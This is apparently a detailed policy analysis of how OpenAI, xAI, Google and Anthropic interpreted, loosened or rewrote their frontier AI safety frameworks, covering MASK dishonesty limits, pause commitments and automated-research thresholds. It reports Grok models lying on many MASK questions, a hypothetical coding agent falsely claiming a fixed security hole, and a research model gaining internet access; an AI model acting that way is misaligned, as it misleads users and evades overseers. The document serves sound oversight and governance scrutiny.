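The response raised another question of interpretation. The framework calls for a halt to development until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards. OpenAI let Astra training continue where it met the new security requirements and paused the rest. That complies if writing down the requirements is enough to end the halt, and OpenAI itself decided that the requirements were adequate. In April 2025, OpenAI had also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Astra reached Critical before the update, and OpenAI was only then rewriting the framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

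### Who decides what an unclear clause means

OpenAI has since described a stricter process in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

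OpenAI was in another pause at the time. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and testing its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the rules that now apply. Frontier training takes place without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

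Safety cases would help with the problem that GPT-5.3-Codex exposed, because they put the burden of proof on the developer. OpenAI would have had to argue that wide internal use of the model was safe, and its lack of a robust test for autonomy would have been a gap in that argument. Halt orders make it much faster to carry out a decision to stop, but neither measure settles which reading of an unclear rule is correct.

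The 2025 framework only partly settles who interprets its rules. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members, can overrule them and can act without them, although the board may reverse the leadership's decisions. The framework does not say who decides what a required safeguard means. OpenAI has said it intends to involve external organisations as its approach develops, but has not announced that any of them will have the power to interpret its rules.

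OpenAI now designates the *Frontier Governance Framework*, rather than the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under California law. That document also contains no equivalent of the disputed line on misalignment. OpenAI's lawyers oversee changes to it, and the company has up to 30 days after a material change to publish its reasons.

OpenAI already has a sensible rule for alarms that may be false. When its monitoring raises a top-priority alarm, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. A similar rule for unclear wording would keep the stricter reading in force until OpenAI had published an amendment. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to put the safeguards in place or openly amend the wording before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

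## xAI and Google: which models a limit covers

The disputes over xAI and Google were about whether a rule covered a particular model. OpenAI and its critics, by contrast, agreed that the Preparedness Framework applied to GPT-5.3-Codex but disagreed about what it required.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the Grok models. Its case is easier to check because it had committed itself to a number, which few developers do. (In their frameworks, as METR observed, xAI and the coding start-up Magic lean much more heavily on benchmark scores than most others.) In its *Risk Management Framework* (xAI, 2025), published on 20 August 2025, xAI made it a condition of deployment that a model have "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". A model that lies on exactly half the questions therefore fails.

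MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that test whether a model sticks to what it believes when pressed to lie. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), testers record the model's answer in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, ask it in a separate situation to find out what it believes, and compare the two. As a hypothetical example, a tester might have the model speak for a tobacco company, ask it whether smoking causes cancer, and then ask the same question in a fresh conversation.

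The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model lies, meaning that it has consistent beliefs and its answer explicitly contradicts them. Questions that the model dodges or has no consistent belief about don't add to the rate, so a score of 49 per cent does not mean that the model answered the other 51 per cent truthfully.

### A limit, and an exception six days later

xAI's framework was late. The Seoul signatories had promised to publish their frameworks by February 2025. That month xAI published only a draft (xAI, 2025), which Gallagher describes as largely placeholders. xAI said it would update the draft within three months, but it took six.

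xAI had written the draft to apply only to future models "not currently in development". According to training dates that xAI published later, it began training Grok 4, Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast in about September 2024, so the draft would have exempted all three. The August version has no such restriction. xAI had once had a clause limiting which models the framework covered, and had taken it out.

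xAI had already released Grok 4 in July without a safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Grok 4's dishonesty rate was 43 per cent, within the new limit.

On 26 August, six days after setting the limit, xAI published the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (xAI, 2025) for a model that writes software. The model had scored 71.9 per cent. xAI had already "quietly released" it under the codename sonic the week before announcing it.

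xAI did not mention the limit in the card. It wrote that the model was for coding, that "we do not expect it to be widely used as general-purpose assistant", and that the score therefore raised no serious concern. It also suggested a cause, which was that its safety training had taught the model to answer any request that didn't show clear criminal intent.

This argument has some merit. xAI ran MASK without the software that normally surrounds a coding model, so the test shows little about how the model behaves when it edits files. The model was also weaker than Grok 4 on every dangerous ability that xAI measured. But xAI acknowledged in the same card that people could use the model for general chat, and gave that as its reason for running the test.

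The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that the limit applied "full stop", whatever a model's abilities or use. Its author also wondered what kind of analysis of loss-of-control risk would leave out coding agents. Gallagher argued that the danger is, if anything, greater when a model acts on its own. A coding agent that falsely reports having fixed a security hole can leave it open in a working system, whereas a chatbot that lies misleads one reader, who may notice.

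xAI wrote in the last section of its framework that the expected benefits of some types of release might outweigh the risks that a benchmark had identified. A coding model could be one of those types. That argument would have been xAI's best defence, but xAI would have had to admit that the model had failed the test and explain why the benefits outweighed the risks, and it did neither in the card.

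The coding argument does not apply to the next model, Grok 4 Fast, a general-purpose assistant released in September that can answer with or without reasoning first. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 47 per cent with reasoning and 63 per cent without. Adding a short instruction to be truthful cut these rates to 21 and 54 per cent, so the mode without reasoning was still over the limit. xAI also contradicted itself about whether users got that instruction, saying in one paragraph that it had put the measure in place and in another that the deployed prompt contained no explicit instruction against deception. Gallagher's account leaves this model out, but it seems to me a clearer breach than the coding model, unless the limit applies only to the mode with the lower dishonesty rate.

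### Can a test tell 49 per cent from 50?

In November 2025 xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 49 per cent for Grok 4.1 Thinking, which reasons before answering. That was one point below the limit. The version that doesn't reason first had a rate of 46 per cent. Gallagher calls the 49 per cent an honesty rate, but it is the rate of dishonesty.

A test of 1,000 questions can't measure that finely. Suppose the questions are a random sample of all the situations in which somebody might press the model to lie. The standard error, roughly the typical gap between the measured rate and the true one, is then

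√(0.49 × 0.51 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.016

or 1.6 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from 46 to 52 per cent, so the true rate could easily be on either side of the limit. A model that really lied half the time would score 49 or lower on about 27 per cent of such tests.

xAI would need about 9,600 questions to get the margin of error down to one point. With 1,000, a score has to be about 47 or lower to be good evidence that the true rate is under half. Grok 4 clears that bar, and so does Grok 4.1 without reasoning. Chance can't explain the coding model's 71.9, which is almost 14 standard errors above the limit.

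xAI could reply that its rule concerns the score on MASK itself, which is a fixed list of questions and not a sample. That is a fair reading, and it makes the error smaller, because only the model's answers can then vary from run to run. Suppose Grok always lies on 400 of the questions, never lies on 420, and lies half the time on the other 180. It will average 490 lies, with a standard deviation of about 7, and will reach the forbidden 500 in roughly one run out of thirteen. xAI gave no error bar and did not say how many times it had run the test.

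Mistakes in running a test can affect its results more than chance does. In the same card, xAI disclosed that its earlier figures for refusing harmful requests came from the English prompts alone, although the test was supposed to cover six languages.

The score of 49 doesn't show whether xAI aimed for it. The company could have trained the model until it just passed, or run the test several times and published the lowest result, but a model whose true rate is 49 per cent would also tend to score about 49 without either. xAI had already published scores of 71.9 and 63 and released those models anyway, so it isn't obvious why it would try to lower this one by a point or two, although critics had complained in the meantime.

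A long series of models scoring just under the limit, or records of discarded runs, would be better evidence of intent. Three of xAI's scores that autumn fell between 46 and 49, which is a little suggestive, but they came from only two models, and one of those also scored 63 in its other mode.

### xAI drops the limit

xAI kept the limit for ten months. In December 2025 it reissued the document as its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (xAI, 2025) to comply with California's SB 53, and repeated the sentence about MASK word for word. If xAI thought the limit had never covered coding models, this was an easy opportunity to write that down.

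xAI changed how it measured compliance before it changed the limit itself. In April 2026, its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported 27 per cent on "a modified version" of MASK, without explaining the modification. xAI also offered a multi-agent mode, in which several agents work on a request together, although nobody had shown that this mode met the limit. It published no score for the mode because the test's instructions interfered with the agents' own.

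On 30 June 2026 xAI (2026) replaced the framework again. The new version contains no MASK limit and no other numerical limit that would stop a release. xAI promises to deploy a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. To decide, it reviews "risk tiers" that it does not specify and forms "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". Eight days after replacing the framework, xAI launched Grok 4.5, as Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026).

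xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) followed six days after the launch. In it, xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 0.67 per cent and called this "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". The score came from MASK-Rectified, xAI's own version of the test, which does not count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. For Grok 4.6 in August, xAI reported 1.90 per cent on the same version, according to the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (xAI, 2026), after correcting its MASK result five days after the card's original date.

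| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty rate | Test | 50% limit in force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | MASK | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | MASK | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | 47% | MASK | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | 63% | MASK | Yes |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | November 2025 | 49% | MASK | Yes |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | November 2025 | 46% | MASK | Yes |
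| Grok 4.20, single agent | April 2026 | 27% | Modified MASK | Yes |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified | No |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.90% | MASK-Rectified | No |

The new scoring rule is reasonable in principle, because a model that speaks for an invented tobacco company at a user's request may be playing a role, which few people would call lying. But xAI did not publish Grok 4.5's score under the old rule or Grok 4.1's under the new one, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall from 49 per cent to under 1 per cent comes from a more honest model rather than more lenient scoring.

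xAI's removal of the limit looks less suspicious than Anthropic's insider footnote, because there is no sign that it kept a model from failing. Still, xAI gave no reason for it in the new framework, and a future model could lie on most of the questions without exceeding any published limit.

### Google's upgraded Deep Think

Google DeepMind calls the thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework Critical Capability Levels. According to the text METR quotes, Google identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and sets each level at the minimum abilities the model would need to do so. For example, one level concerns a model that gives people with low to medium resources enough help with weapons of mass destruction to cause severe additional expected harm.

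According to Gallagher, Google promised new evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

On 12 February 2026 Google released an upgrade to Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer before answering. The upgraded mode scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project, for which Gallagher writes, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card.

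Gallagher reports the dates, the scores and Google's two replies as fact, but infers from the timing that the upgraded Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If so, users had an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. The inference is plausible, but Google told the group otherwise, and a company can finish two products in the same week. It also isn't known what the additional evaluations covered. Google may have kept its promise to test but not published the results.

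The increase on ARC-AGI-2 seems clearly "material", although the comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of the upgrade because it sets a mode that reasons at length against the ordinary model rather than the previous Deep Think. Google might also argue that skill at puzzles is weak evidence of skill at making weapons. But the phrase Gallagher quotes is about performance in general, and Google would need to rerun the weapons tests to find out whether better reasoning carries over to weapons.

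Google's first answer has a weakness even if it is true. Longer reasoning is a form of elicitation that can let the same model do much more, so tests of Gemini 3 Pro would show what Deep Think can do only if Google had run them with a comparable amount of reasoning.

A year earlier, Google did not dispute that Gemini 2.5 Pro needed a report, but it published the report late. It released the model in March 2025 and the model card about three weeks later. Google explained that the first release was experimental, but people could use the model during those weeks. Similarly, in November 2025, xAI gave preliminary versions of Grok 4.1 to a growing share of its users for two weeks before it published the model card (xAI, 2025).

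### What counts as a covered model

xAI's argument for leaving a model out concerned its purpose, and Google's concerned its ancestry. Purpose is the weaker ground. xAI could say what it expected customers to do with Grok Code Fast 1, but it sold general access to the model and couldn't hold them to it. Ancestry is a better reason, since nobody wants a company to repeat months of testing after every small fix, and OpenAI relies on much the same reasoning for its fine-tuned models. But only Google knows which model is running under the name Deep Think, so outsiders have to take the argument on trust.

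A definition along these lines would have settled both cases:

> A covered model is any model that people outside the company can use, in each mode the developer offers, whatever its name, purpose or release label. It needs its own tests before release if its weights differ from those of the last tested version, or if it scores more than ten points higher than that version on any benchmark in a published list.

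Under this definition, Grok Code Fast 1 is a covered model, and its result of 71.9 per cent would have barred xAI from releasing it. The same goes for Grok 4 Fast without reasoning. If ARC-AGI-2 were on the list, Deep Think would have needed new tests whichever model it ran on, because it scored 53.5 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro. Calling Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental would not have postponed its tests, but the deadline for publishing its model card would need a separate rule.

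This would require more testing. xAI put out several versions of its coding model during the week of the quiet release and promised improvements "in days rather than weeks", and it could not run a full set of expert trials on each. But it could easily rerun an automated test like MASK on each version and reserve the slow, expensive trials for those that pass the ten-point mark. A developer could still exempt coding models, but it would have to write the exemption into the definition before it knew their scores.

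## Anthropic withdraws its commitment to pause

On 24 February 2026, four months before xAI deleted its limit on dishonesty, Anthropic dropped the most expensive response its framework required. Since 2023, its RSP had committed it to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with goals, regular reports and a few promises that depend on what competitors do.

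In the first version, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with the safety procedures those models required. It also included an exception, which commentators call the escape clause. In an analysis of version 3.0 for the research organisation GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund trace how the clause broadened. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a case in which a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to stop that actor. In the second version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

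Suppose a competitor with poor security but no bad intentions was a month away from releasing a model above one of Anthropic's thresholds. The 2023 clause would not have freed Anthropic from its promise, but the wider clause could have. Anthropic's changelog listed eleven notable changes from the October 2024 revision but did not include the widening of this clause.

### Plans, recommendations and reports

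In version 3.0, Anthropic separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from those it believes the whole industry needs. It writes of the second group that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The gap between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry is widest for the most dangerous abilities. One threshold concerns models that could help expert teams make biological weapons far deadlier than COVID-19. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. It recommends that the industry provide a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not misuse or steal the model. That would probably require security at level 4 on a scale devised by the think tank RAND, which is enough to resist theft by hostile states. GovAI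 points out that Anthropic's old policy presented that level of security as the company's own future duty. Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place.

Anthropic also promised to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". One goal is for its in-house testers to find more jailbreaks than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to report flaws. Another is to keep central records of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour. Anthropic will grade its own progress. It says it will "strive to avoid" weakening a goal simply because it can't meet it, but doesn't rule it out.

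The third new element is the Risk Report, which Anthropic will publish every three to six months. It covers all publicly available models and any internal models that pose significant extra risk, including those that carry out large-scale research without human direction. In each report, Anthropic must assess the overall level of risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.

If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that other developers' models already make the world dangerous, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

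Anthropic's old policy required it, at least on paper, to stop after a finding of unacceptable risk, whereas the new one requires it to explain itself. Williams and Freund doubt that a report admitting unacceptable risk but defending the release would cause as much alarm as a pause.

### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic retained a promise to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that reaches Anthropic's AI R&D threshold. A third promise requires effort but not delay.

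| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, as needed, until it does |
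| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

These promises don't cover the situation that worries people most. If Anthropic and two competitors are all within a few months of a highly capable model, and only one of the competitors can show that its model is safe, neither promise applies. The first requires Anthropic to have a clear lead. The second requires every close competitor to be careful, so one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from any duty to delay.

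Both duties to delay begin only once Anthropic has good evidence about its competitors, so uncertainty also favours continuing development. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack this information. Version 2.0 had instead put the burden of proof on Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), a post published the same day. He did not want Anthropic to face a very costly pause merely because it didn't know what was happening inside other companies, and he rated both the upsides and the downsides of these promises as "pretty low".

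Anthropic does not promise to delay a model below the AI R&D threshold, no matter how much the model could help someone make a weapon. It promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections, but Williams and Freund found it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to do so.

### The case for dropping the promise

Anthropic's official reasoning starts with a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses alone, the least careful developers set the pace. In its announcement, Anthropic also said that it had expected its thresholds to produce agreement about risk, but that they mostly hadn't.

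Anthropic's main example is biology. Its models had begun to pass most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but these results didn't show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are released before they finish. A company that paused on evidence like this would struggle to persuade anyone else to follow. Karnofsky expected such a company to look "deluded and over-alarmist" while its competitors raised money and hired more easily.

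The next safeguards would also have been far more burdensome than ASL-3. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed hackers at the higher thresholds, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross those thresholds within two years. RAND describes its highest security level, level 5, as "currently not possible". Karnofsky saw no plausible way to secure the models in time without a pause, potentially lasting years, or restrictions with much the same effect.

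Karnofsky's own main argument is that such a promise puts pressure on the people who assess the models. If they found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic would have to pause or slow down alone, which could be extremely damaging to the company and, in Karnofsky's view, would do the public little good. Because the assessors knew this before they began, they were under an "enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that the safeguards would be ready in time. Karnofsky does not think that Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but reports having felt the pressure.

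Karnofsky also thinks the old promises misdirected work. Anthropic's staff disagreed about whether the ASL-3 security standard covered skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, the people the company excluded in its May 2025 footnote. They put a lot of effort into limiting how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems, perhaps at the expense of routine security. Work on protection against jailbreaks went better, and Karnofsky credits the RSP with getting many departments to cooperate on it. He concludes that a safety goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable.

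Instead of withdrawing its promise, Anthropic could have kept it and defined the higher safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them. Outsiders would have found this harder to notice than a deleted promise, but Anthropic rejected it as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It could also have waited and invoked the escape clause. Karnofsky thought this defensible but feared it would teach other developers that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. Williams and Freund preferred an open withdrawal, arguing that relying on the clause would have given Anthropic a reason to understate how much its own models added to the danger.

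### The people who relied on it

Zvi Mowshowitz accepts much of this. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he thanks the company for announcing the change before it needed to break the promise. But he argues that the change still broke the promise, that people had relied on it, and that Anthropic had benefited from their reliance.

The best evidence for this is an exchange on the forum LessWrong. A critic had complained that the RSP was unclear about when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the document. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus was tied so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

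Hubinger replied in 2026 that he had been describing what the policy said, not promising that it would never change. That is a fair reading of his words, since the complaint was about clarity. But the critic had asked when Anthropic would actually pause, and most people would have taken his confident answer as a prediction of what the company would do. Another employee, Drake Thomas, conceded that many staff had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were. He called this "pretty poor judgement" and accepted some of the blame.

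Karnofsky's 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer had suggested an escape clause that would apply if a developer outside the commitments was close to building more capable models. Readers quoted the passage in the discussion under his post, and Habryka agreed that Karnofsky had been consistent. But Karnofsky was surprised that people gave so few specifics about who had promised what, and who had made major decisions because of those promises.

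Habryka's other objection applies to any commitment that its author can cancel. He compared the RSP to a website's privacy policy that promises never to share private messages but lets the owner rewrite the policy at any time. If the owner then shared a user's messages, it would be little comfort to the user that the policy had been changed first.

Karnofsky answered that Anthropic could not in practice revise the policy whenever it liked. He had begun pushing for the change in February 2025, and it took a year. The process did slow the change, but it took place entirely inside the company. According to Thomas, staff could read early discussions of something like version 3.0 in January 2025. The public learned of it thirteen months later, on the day it took effect. In the meantime, Anthropic issued two revisions of the old policy and activated ASL-3 under it.

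The two sides disagree most about how outsiders should respond when a developer loosens a promise. Karnofsky wants them to judge the change on its merits, without presuming that loosening is bad. Mowshowitz replies that public anger was the only thing enforcing the promise, so a company that asks people not to be angry is asking them to stop enforcing it. Karnofsky's approach would be better if outsiders could judge the merits, but much of the evidence about Anthropic's models and safeguards is private. When outsiders can't check the reasons for a change, it is sensible to be somewhat suspicious if the change saves the developer money.

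### Whether rivals followed

Williams and Freund worried that other developers would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything like Risk Reports. So far the evidence is mixed. xAI dropped its numerical limit without giving a reason, while OpenAI kept its requirement to halt development at the Critical level.

Their overall verdict on version 3.0 was also mixed. Their first reaction was "rather negative", but they became more positive after studying the reports and the roadmap. They were less troubled than others by the loss of the pause commitment, because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They still objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports.

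Habryka went further and declared conditional promises finished: "There are no ifs, there are also no thens." He thought that safety advocates should press governments for rules that take effect immediately. But Karnofsky saw so little political support for slowing AI down that he thought the failure of conditional promises was an even stronger argument against campaigning for an immediate pause. Habryka still agreed that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. He mainly wanted the company to face consequences for having made the promise.

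On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement's organisers cited Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause. The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still opposes a general pause. In an essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he asked for legislation to let governments block risky training at every leading developer, which would address the collective action problem.

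### Does a milder response make honest findings more likely?

Karnofsky's argument implies a trade-off that a little arithmetic makes clearer. Suppose a model really has crossed a threshold. The protection that the public can expect from the trigger is roughly

chance that the developer declares the crossing × harm that the response then prevents

If a pause would prevent 10 units of harm, but developers facing one would admit to only 40 per cent of threshold crossings, the expected protection is 4 units. If developers facing a milder response would admit to 90 per cent, that response would have to prevent about 4.4 units to match the pause. A response half as protective as a pause would therefore prevent more harm overall, but one a third as protective would prevent less.

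These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on developers' honesty under the strict rule. If developers would have declared 80 per cent of crossings anyway, the milder response would have to be almost nine-tenths as protective as a pause. This is a problem for Karnofsky, who does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls under the old policy. If he is right, removing the promise could do little to make assessments more honest at the thresholds Anthropic's models had approached so far. His best reply is that the pressure to make unreasonable calls would have grown as the models neared the higher thresholds, where a finding meant a long pause. That is plausible, but it had not been tested when Anthropic removed the promise.

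Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 and OpenAI's finding that Astra was Critical suggest that developers sometimes reach honest findings even when the required response is burdensome. Both developers instead weakened their responses, Anthropic through the insider footnote and OpenAI by letting some of Astra's training continue. Outsiders get to see cases like these, but a developer that wrongly concludes that its model is below a threshold announces nothing unusual, so many such errors could occur without any public record.

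A milder response doesn't remove the pressure either, because Anthropic still has to defend its releases in its Risk Reports, and a finding of high risk could drive away customers or lead to regulation. Another danger is that nobody might react to an honest finding. Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, worried about a "frog-boiling" effect in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. Crossing a threshold that required a pause would at least have set one off.

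Anthropic's pause on general releases in November 2026 shows that it can pause without having promised to. Karnofsky had always allowed for this possibility. Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, but the pause is too recent to tell whether it meets that condition. It applies to releases, whereas the old commitment also covered training, and no outsider could have worked out from version 3.0 when the pause would begin.

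Some responses would demand more of Anthropic than publishing an explanation but would harm the company less than a full pause. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for the safety goals in its roadmap. If the AI R&D threshold triggered that minimum, Anthropic would have much less to fear from declaring that a model had crossed it than if it triggered a pause, and outsiders could check whether Anthropic had moved the staff and money.

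## How Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research was rewritten

Under such a rule, Anthropic would not have to move staff and money until it declared that a model had reached its AI R&D threshold. It introduced that threshold in October 2024 and has redefined it four times since.

| Version | What counts as reaching the threshold | Required response | Effect on the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 15 October 2024 | A model can do the whole job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or can bring two years' growth in effective compute, at the 2018–2024 average, in one year | At least ASL-3 security and probably more; a strong case about the risk of misaligned goals | New threshold |
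| 2.1, 31 March 2025 | The same two abilities, now separate levels: AI R&D-4 (the researcher's job) and AI R&D-5 (the acceleration) | AI R&D-4: ASL-3 security and an affirmative case on misalignment. AI R&D-5: at least ASL-4 security and probably an affirmative case | Clarified |
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | A model could bring about, in one year, as much AI progress as two years brought in 2018–2024 | Ambitious security research, central records of AI development, alignment assessments, better in-house red-teaming, and Risk Reports with outside review | Raised, because AI R&D-4 is gone |
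| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI | As in 3.0 | Mostly clarified, with a new baseline |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | As in 3.1, but the pace must also be double the fastest sustained pace from before AI helped significantly, and further acceleration must seem likely | As in 3.0 | Raised |

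Anthropic's updates page links to a marked-up comparison for version 3.1, but not for version 2.1, which split the threshold, or version 3.0, which removed the lower level. Readers have to find the changes in those two versions themselves, though a markup of 3.0 would have been little use because Anthropic rewrote nearly all of it.

### One threshold becomes two

Anthropic gave the acceleration in version 2.0 a number. It estimated that the effective compute of the best models had grown about 35-fold a year between early 2018 and early 2024. In version 2.1, Anthropic shows the calculation:

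4.2 (more computing power) × 2.8 (better algorithms) × 3 (improvements after training) ≈ 35

This growth compounds, so two years' growth in one year is 35 × 35, or 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. The factor of 3 was an "informal estimate". If Anthropic had estimated 2 instead, yearly growth would have been about 24-fold and the threshold about 550.

Version 2.1 changed the security required for each ability without making either threshold harder to reach. In version 2.0, Anthropic had expected to need more than ASL-3 security at the threshold, especially after a dramatic acceleration. In version 2.1, it decided ASL-3 security was enough for a model that could do a junior researcher's job and made ASL-4 security the minimum for the dramatic acceleration.

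Version 2.1 also dropped the definition's mention of tasks as evidence. Under version 2.0, Anthropic would decide whether a model could do the researcher's job "as assessed by performance on representative tasks", a phrase quoted in the LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. Within a year of the change, which looked like a minor edit at the time, Anthropic was relying mainly on its employees' opinions to make that decision.

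### Sixteen employees and Claude Opus 4.6

Under both versions, Anthropic had to show that a model was below the threshold. If a model couldn't handle a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, Anthropic accepted that as proof, because such a model can't do a researcher's job either. Once a model can do those tasks, Anthropic needs harder tests.

To assess whether Claude Opus 4.5 had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic tested it on the hard problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and on two in-house sets of AI research tasks, which included training a language model and writing a compiler. It also surveyed its staff about the model. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 was below the threshold, but noted that this was becoming difficult to establish.

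By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model had saturated most of the company's autonomy tests, scoring too high for them to measure its limits. One task was to speed up kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on AI chips. SmarterX, which covers AI for businesses, reported that Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup, above the 300-fold speedup that Anthropic considered equivalent to 40 hours of human work.

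Anthropic therefore based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that helps it carry out long tasks). The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

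Eleven employees chose that answer and five did not. Anthropic contacted the five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Four then put the chance below 50 per cent, and the fifth never directly answered the question. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic nevertheless wrote that no participant thought the model had reached the threshold.

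On 10 February Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out AI R&D-4 now required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It had foreseen this when it launched Opus 4.5, and had promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the Opus 4.6 report, also on 10 February. This was a real precaution, because the report covers some of the same ground as the affirmative case that AI R&D-4 would have required.

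In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz responded to the use of a staff survey with "Yikes". He agreed that Anthropic could release the model under ASL-3, but thought that its system for making such decisions had broken down and that every other company's system was worse.

Anthropic can argue that it followed the wording of its policy, because the test in version 2.1 was whether a model was "unlikely" to reach a threshold, and the lowest survey answer used the same word. But a rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer gives little protection if a 49 per cent chance of crossing the threshold satisfies it.

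### METR's review of the survey

In May 2026 METR published its review of the part of the Risk Report on automated research. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. But METR found the evidence in the report inadequate, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone. It relied instead on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. Anthropic did not have the evidence from those months when it decided to release the model.

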